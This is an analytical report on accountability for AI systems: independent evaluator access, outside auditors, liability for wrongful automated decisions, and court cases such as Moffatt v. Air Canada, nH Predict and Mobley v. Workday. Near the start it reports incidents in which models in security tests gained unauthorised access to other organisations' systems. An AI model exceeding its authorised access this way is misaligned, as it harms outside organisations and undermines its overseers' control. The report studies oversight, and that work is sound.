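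The terms of access changed in the autumn. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get access similar to its employees', and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments* in November, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators see | What the company can do to their report |
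|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, review by Jurkovic and colleagues | One internal report | Veto or redact it (Anthropic did neither) |
| Anthropic, embedded METR staff | Much of what employees see | Require narrow redactions, but not veto it |
| OpenAI, four embedded assessors | Whatever falls within an agreed scope | Redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

Redaction can matter a great deal even when the audited company has no veto. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing parts, and it listed the kinds of evidence it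 could and couldn't discuss.

Readers of a financial audit don't see the auditor's working papers either. They rely on common standards and on inspectors who can examine those papers, whereas METR's readers have to rely on METR. The comparison with bank examiners is also limited, because examiners have legal powers and METR's access depends on the company's consent.

Preparing for an outside evaluator can reveal a fault before the evaluator examines anything. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought this was possible. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity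 incidents* (2026) reports that staff assembling transcripts for METR in August came across a fourth incident in a set the search had missed.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The scan found the same four incidents again and no others as serious. This is much stronger evidence than the first search provided, although it relies on one of the company's own models to judge the flagged transcripts. The July search had missed transcripts that were not on the list it sampled from, so a larger sample from that list would not have found them.

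### Outside auditors by 31 December

The US government now wants outside auditors at more of these companies. On 3 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines implement voluntary commitments that the companies signed with President Trump in September.

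The deadlines alone don't determine who counts as an outside auditor, what an audit must cover, or whether anyone outside the company will read the result. They also don't determine whether a company may dismiss an auditor whose findings it dislikes, or what happens if it misses a deadline. An evaluator such as METR would probably conduct a very different audit from a large accounting firm, because METR specialises in testing what models can do, while the accounting firm specialises in checking whether a company follows its procedures.

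The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because companies have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. The first contracts may therefore have to define the work without those standards. If the contracts set a narrow scope, the auditors could fulfill them without testing the most important controls.

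## Who answers for a wrong decision made by a learned system?

When an audit or an appeal shows that a refusal was wrong, somebody has to pay the claimant, and somebody has to prevent similar refusals. Suppose one of the insurer's 200 claimants appeals over a claim worth 2,000. The reviewer upholds the refusal, and an ombudsman later finds that the claim was valid. Many people and firms contributed to this mistake, so each can blame another.

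### Seven parties to one refusal

The vendor trained its model on past claims bought from a data supplier. An integrator, a consultancy hired by the insurer, connected the model to the claims software and decided how to fill in missing fields. The insurer's risk officer approved the model, and an outside auditor found no errors in 60 randomly chosen files.

| Party | What it knew | What it could change | What it can plausibly deny |
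|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Which kinds of claim it had collected | What it collected | Knowing how anyone would use the data |
| Model provider | Which kinds were scarce in the data, if it counted | The model and its documentation | Choosing the threshold or seeing this claim |
| Integrator | How the software filled in missing fields | Those rules | Training the model or deciding claims |
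| Deployer (the insurer) | The policy's wording, the threshold, the results of appeals | Whether and how to use the model | Knowing of the rare kind, until an appeal succeeded |
| Reviewer | This file, and the model's verdict on it | This one decision | Having the time, or any reason, to doubt the model |
| Risk officer | The test results and the average error rate | Limits on the model's use, further tests | Seeing a problem in any report |
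| Auditor | 60 files and the agreed criterion | The choice of tests, within the contract | Promising to search for rare faults |

All seven denials could be true. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains that a firm using a system may not learn of a risk because suppliers may keep it confidential, they may not realise they created it, or it may arise only when several firms' technologies interact. The paper suggests allocating responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, without reducing the responsibility of the firm using the system.

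By those measures, most of the responsibility falls on the insurer and the model provider. The provider could have counted the rare combinations in its training data, and the insurer could have had handlers read the refused claims that had those combinations. The reviewer's share is harder to judge, because the reviewer made the final decision on this claim but had no influence over the other 199.

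### Is anyone to blame?

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), and all four appear in the insurer's case. The first is "many hands", which the table illustrates. The second is that people treat bugs as a natural hazard of software. Machine learning makes this excuse sound more reasonable, because a vendor that promised 99.9% accuracy can describe the 200 refusals as expected error, even though they share a cause that somebody could have found. The third is blaming the computer, as when a claims handler tells a customer that "the system" refused. The fourth is ownership without liability, for instance if the vendor keeps all rights in the model while its contract disclaims responsibility for the results. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum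 co-wrote, revisits the barriers for machine learning and discusses ways to weaken them.

Nissenbaum's barriers make it hard to identify a responsible person, but one may still exist. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias made the stronger claim that sometimes nobody is responsible. He argued that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it. A machine that learns acquires rules that nobody wrote and may keep changing them in use, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator meets this condition. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept the gap in responsibility.

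The argument fits the insurer only in part. Nobody predicted this refusal, but anyone could have discovered it by submitting a similar claim, because the model's parameters are fixed. The insurer also controlled whether to use the model and whether a person would read each refusal. Any gap in responsibility closed when the first such appeal succeeded. From then on the insurer had a file showing that its system refused valid claims, and could have searched for other such refusals.

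Deborah Johnson gave a more general reply in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), arguing that whether a responsibility gap exists depends on how people choose to assign responsibility, not on how complex the technology is. The law already makes employers pay for harm their drivers cause at work, even though employers can't predict everything a driver will do. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) similarly treats accountability as mainly forward-looking, meaning that someone takes on a duty in advance and a forum can impose consequences if they neglect it.

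I think this reply works for compensation but is weaker for blame. A legislature can make the insurer pay, but it can't make anyone there deserve punishment. John Danaher called this the "retribution gap" in a 2016 article. People who suffer serious harm often want a culprit as well as a payment. The gap probably matters less when a claimant is owed 2,000 than when someone has died.

A third theory predicts that the human operator will get the blame for a system's failure unless someone assigns responsibility carefully. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this operator, who absorbs the blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs a collision. One case in her 2019 article is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot had disconnected, and the pilots lost control. They received much of the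 criticism, although years of automation had given them little practice in flying by hand at that altitude.

At the insurer, the reviewer is the person closest to the decision. When a claimant appeals, the company can truthfully tell the ombudsman that a trained employee read the file and made the final decision. But no employee reads the files of the 190 claimants who never appeal, so there is no individual to take the blame for those decisions.

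### How well people check a model

Whether the reviewer deserves any blame depends partly on how well a careful person could have done the job. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced group chose the correct category 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy also fell, from 82% to 46%. Reading mammograms is very different from reviewing insurance claims, but a reviewer who relied on the model as heavily as the least experienced radiologists would correct only about two of the ten wrongful refusals that reach an appeal.

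Other studies show that review can work. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied an American child welfare office where a software fault had made some risk scores wrong. The call workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had information about the families that the model lacked. An insurance reviewer who phones the claimant might have the same advantage, but one who sees only the model's inputs wouldn't.

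It also matters whether reviewers see the model's verdict before or after they judge a case. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which people judged defendants in simulated criminal cases. Wrong advice from a supposed AI system harmed their judgements more if they saw it before forming their own. The insurer could therefore hide the model's verdict until the reviewer has recorded a decision, which would cost little. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results where people were better than the AI and worsen them where the AI was better.

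Companies often offer the override rate, the share of the model's decisions that reviewers change, as evidence of oversight. A very low rate may mean that reviewers are careless or that the model makes few mistakes. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), by Niklas and colleagues, reported that job-centre clerks changed fewer than 1% of the profiles that software assigned to unemployed people. Of the insurer's 100,000 refusals, 200 were wrongful, so reviewers who read them all and made no mistakes would overturn only 0.2%. Careless reviewers who overturned 200 at random would have the same rate, but on average would correct fewer than one of the wrongful refusals. Testing reviewers on planted files with known errors would distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones.

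Review times can be more revealing, at least when they are impossibly short. A lawsuit against the American health insurer Cigna alleges that its PxDx system let doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. At that speed, one doctor could confirm all 100,000 of the invented insurer's refusals in about 28 hours, while reading them at half an hour each would take 50,000 hours. Wendell Potter is a former Cigna executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices, and the allegation remains untested. The U.S. District Court's *Minute Order* (2026) gives the two sides until late February 2027 to file arguments about whether the case can proceed as a class action.

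Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies and argues that people mostly can't do the checking that such policies expect of them. It also argues that requiring this checking anyway creates a false sense of security, which makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed algorithms and avoid responsibility for the harm. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and obtain public approval before adopting the algorithm.

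The child welfare study is consistent with Green's proposal, which would permit oversight of a kind that had been shown to work. It suggests that "human review" is too broad a category to accept or reject as a whole. A reviewer with independent information, enough time and the authority to disagree is a real control. If the insurer's reviewer lacked all three, whoever designed the job should be responsible for a missed error, rather than the reviewer.

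### The duty in one place, the records in another

Even a company that accepts responsibility for a decision may be unable to reconstruct it. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes an "accountability horizon" beyond which a company can't see who else contributed to a system or what they did. The insurer knows its vendor but may not know which cloud company runs the model or where the data supplier got its claims. Researchers can't easily trace these connections either. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds relatively little documentation of which organisations depend on which.

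*Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Jankov and Piernot's November 2026 analysis for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, applies this to European law. The organisation that must explain a decision often doesn't hold the evidence it needs. Its software may log only an AI service's inputs and outputs, while the vendor or the vendor's suppliers hold the rest of the record.

Small losses at each firm add up. Suppose that reconstructing a refusal takes records from six firms, and that each independently has a 90% chance of still holding its part. The chance of a complete reconstruction is then

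0.9⁶ ≈ 53%

The insurer could improve those odds by having the contract require the vendor to keep its records for a set period and produce them on request. The vendor has much less reason to agree to this once a dispute has started.

Courts can also move the duty to the firm that has the evidence. In its 2023 judgment on SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise an applicant could have no remedy, because the agency would say it only supplied a score and the lender would say it didn't know how the agency had calculated it.

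### A chatbot and a benefits scandal

The simplest of four well-known disputes is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt had asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares for a trip after his grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the bereavement discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, which contradicted the airline's policy on another page of its website. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether from a static page or a chatbot.

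The airline had to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. Moffatt won without any technical evidence. Air Canada hadn't explained what kind of chatbot it used, but the tribunal could still find it careless because the answer was wrong and the airline had done too little to ensure accuracy. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but it shows that opacity matters little when a claimant has a screenshot of the mistake and a correct policy to compare it with.

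In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority used a self-learning model from 2013 to select benefit applications for manual checks. *Xenophobic Machines*, a 2021 report by Amnesty International, found that the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor. The official who checked a high-risk application received no reason for its score. Small paperwork mistakes could then lead the authority to reclaim a whole year's benefits, often tens of thousands of euros. The authority relied on a strict reading of the law, which the highest administrative court accepted until 2019.

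*Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee's report from December 2020, criticised ministers, the tax authority, parliament itself and the administrative courts. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned the next month, but he also led the next government. The data protection authority later fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros over its use of nationality data. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation.

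This is Nissenbaum's problem of many hands at the scale of a state. The model was only part of the cause, because it selected whom to examine but did not set the repayment rules. If the tax authority had selected families at random under the same rules, it would still have ruined many of them, though without singling out those with foreign nationality.

### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The provider and the deployer of nH Predict belong to the same group, so neither can blame an outside supplier. UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, owns naviHealth, which built the software. According to Potter, nH Predict compares a patient with about six million others in a database and projects how many days of rehabilitation the patient will need. Gene Lokken broke his leg and ankle at 91, and his family paid for nearly a year of his care after UnitedHealth stopped covering it. The family's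 2023 lawsuit alleges that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors. UnitedHealth denies that the software makes coverage decisions.

The complaint about nH Predict alleges that about 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Many reports give the 90% as nH Predict's error rate, but it covers only appealed denials. If both figures refer to the same denials, appeals reversed 0.18% of all denials and upheld 0.02%. Nobody knows how many of the others were wrong, so the true error rate could be anything from 0.18% to 99.98%. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high, but we also can't assume that the denials nobody appealed were correct.

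The surviving claims don't depend on that number. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) recounts that federal law displaced several of the state-law claims, but that the claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith could proceed. Those claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept the promise, made to members in its documents, that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions.

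The March order also shows which evidence a court may consider useful. UnitedHealth must hand over documents about how nH Predict works, why the company developed it, whether it was meant to replace physicians, how an internal AI board oversaw it, and how the company evaluated and paid the relevant staff. It doesn't have to produce the software's data, rules or source code. The staff records could matter a great deal, because an employee who risks discipline for departing from a projection isn't much of an independent check on it. Potter cites internal documents that set a target for 2023 of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days.

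Collecting the evidence has been slow. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29* reports that the company needed an extra month, partly because some records went back nearly nine years. The plaintiffs also want compensation for members who overpaid for their insurance. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that members paid for human review and would have paid less had they known about nH Predict. On 1 September the judge allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which broadly prevents courts from second-guessing prices filed with a regulator.

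The court hasn't yet decided whether the case can proceed as a class action. Its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), from May, set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for the plaintiffs' motion and required the parties to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may have changed, because in its *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September the court postponed the plaintiffs' expert evidence by a month and asked both sides to propose new dates for the remaining steps.

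### Can a vendor answer for its customers' decisions?

*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a vendor can be held responsible when somebody else makes the final decision. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that use Workday's recruitment software, and says that all of them rejected him. He alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court refused in an early ruling to treat Workday as an employment agency, because nothing suggested that it recruited candidates. But the court accepted that Workday could be an "agent" of the employers if they had delegated to it the job of rejecting or advancing applicants. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), from a law firm that represents employers, says the court ruled this way partly to avoid loopholes in liability.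 The European court reasoned similarly about SCHUFA.

In 2025 Workday argued that its software doesn't recommend candidates or screen them out. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California pointed out in its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) that one feature compares applicants with a job's requirements and rates the match from "strong" to "low". The judge let Mobley notify other applicants over 40, and more than 15,000 have joined the age claim. This doesn't establish that Workday discriminated, because the plaintiffs needed only plausible allegations at that stage.

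Two rulings in 2026 kept *Mobley v. Workday* going. Bussing read the order of 6 March and concluded that little had changed, though some coverage treated it as a major development (*What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*). In June the judge refused to dismiss the claims under California law (Law360, *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*).

On 10 November Workday asked the court to break up the age group and to reject wider classes that could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the two filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says that each customer chooses whether to switch on the disputed features. It also says there is no evidence that the features scored most of the people who joined. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

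Workday's best argument is that the plaintiffs lack the evidence they need. To win their age claim, they must show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible and prove that one caused the other. According to Workday, the data the two sides have exchanged don't include ages. It also argues that the plaintiffs' statements describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that hadn't. That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because people who join a lawsuit about rejections will report rejections from both groups of employers. A proper test would compare how older and younger applicants fared with the features on and off.

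If Workday loses, its customers may also be liable. *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire*, an alert from the law firm SGR, says the court has ordered Workday to produce its customer list, and warns of joint liability and disputes over who must reimburse whom.

### What a claimant has to prove

How much opacity matters in court depends on the kind of claim.

| Claim | What the claimant must prove | Does the model's opacity matter? |
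|---|---|---|
| Breach of the insurance policy | The policy covered the loss and the insurer didn't pay | Hardly |
| Negligence | Somebody was careless, and this caused the loss | Yes, because the evidence of care is in company files |
| Disparate impact (US age law) | A practice caused a significant disparity | Yes, and the claimant also needs data on other people |
| EU product liability | A defect caused injury or another covered kind of damage | Yes, but courts can order disclosure or presume a defect |

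The first route is the best for the 200 refusals, because a claimant with a valid policy and a damaged roof doesn't have to show that anyone was careless or how the model reached its score. A contractual promise to pay is close to strict liability, which means liability without fault.

Negligence requires a judgement about what a careful company would have done. American judges sometimes use a formula from a 1947 case about a drifting barge. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

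B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of that harm. Suppose reading the refusals among the scarce combinations takes 100 hours at 50 an hour, so B is 5,000. The wrongful refusals cost claimants 400,000 a year. Skipping the search was then careless if it had more than a 1.25% chance of uncovering such a fault. A claimant could make a strong case with those numbers, but they would have to learn from the vendor's records that the scarce combinations existed.

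The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes some of these claims easier. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers are liable for defective products even if they took care, but the claimant must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Claimants who present a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.

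The court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence, if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult after disclosure, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

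Suppose a diagnostic program misses a patient's obvious infection and the patient loses a leg. Perhaps nobody can explain the program's output, but an expert could testify that its maker should have expected it to recognise the infection. If the maker refused to hand over its test results, the court would presume that the program was defective. The directive doesn't help the insurer's claimants in this way, because it covers personal injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses. The European Commission proposed a companion directive that would have eased the burden of proof in fault-based claims about AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

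Strict liability also doesn't guarantee that the insurer will look for its errors. If only ten claimants appeal successfully, it pays them a total of 20,000 a year. If it finds the error, it owes all 200 claimants a total of 400,000. It is financially better off not looking, whether or not claimants have to prove fault. Class actions reduce this advantage by including people who never complained. But if a court orders the insurer to pay only what it already owed, the insurer still loses nothing by not looking, so interest, penalties or damages for bad faith are also needed.

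### Duties before anything goes wrong

Regulation can require a company to look for faults before anyone sues. For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act divides these duties between the system's provider and its deployer. Providers must manage risks, check the quality of their training data, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts its own name on it, takes on the provider's duties. These rules will apply to the uses listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027.

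The act also requires providers to help overseers stay aware that people tend to rely too much on a system's output. Awareness is a modest goal, given how poorly even experienced radiologists did with wrong advice. The act doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so Green's objection applies to it too. Breaches can lead to fines, but these go to the state, not to the person the system harmed.

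British financial regulation assigns duties to individuals. Banks and insurers must give each senior manager a written statement of responsibilities. If a firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, the regulator can punish the manager personally, but only if it proves they didn't take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. The claims director at the insurer couldn't use the defence that the vendor was responsible for the model.

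A case involving ordinary software shows how this works. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. A supplier in the same corporate group had done much of the work. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 for relying on the supplier's assurances that it was ready without doing enough to check them.
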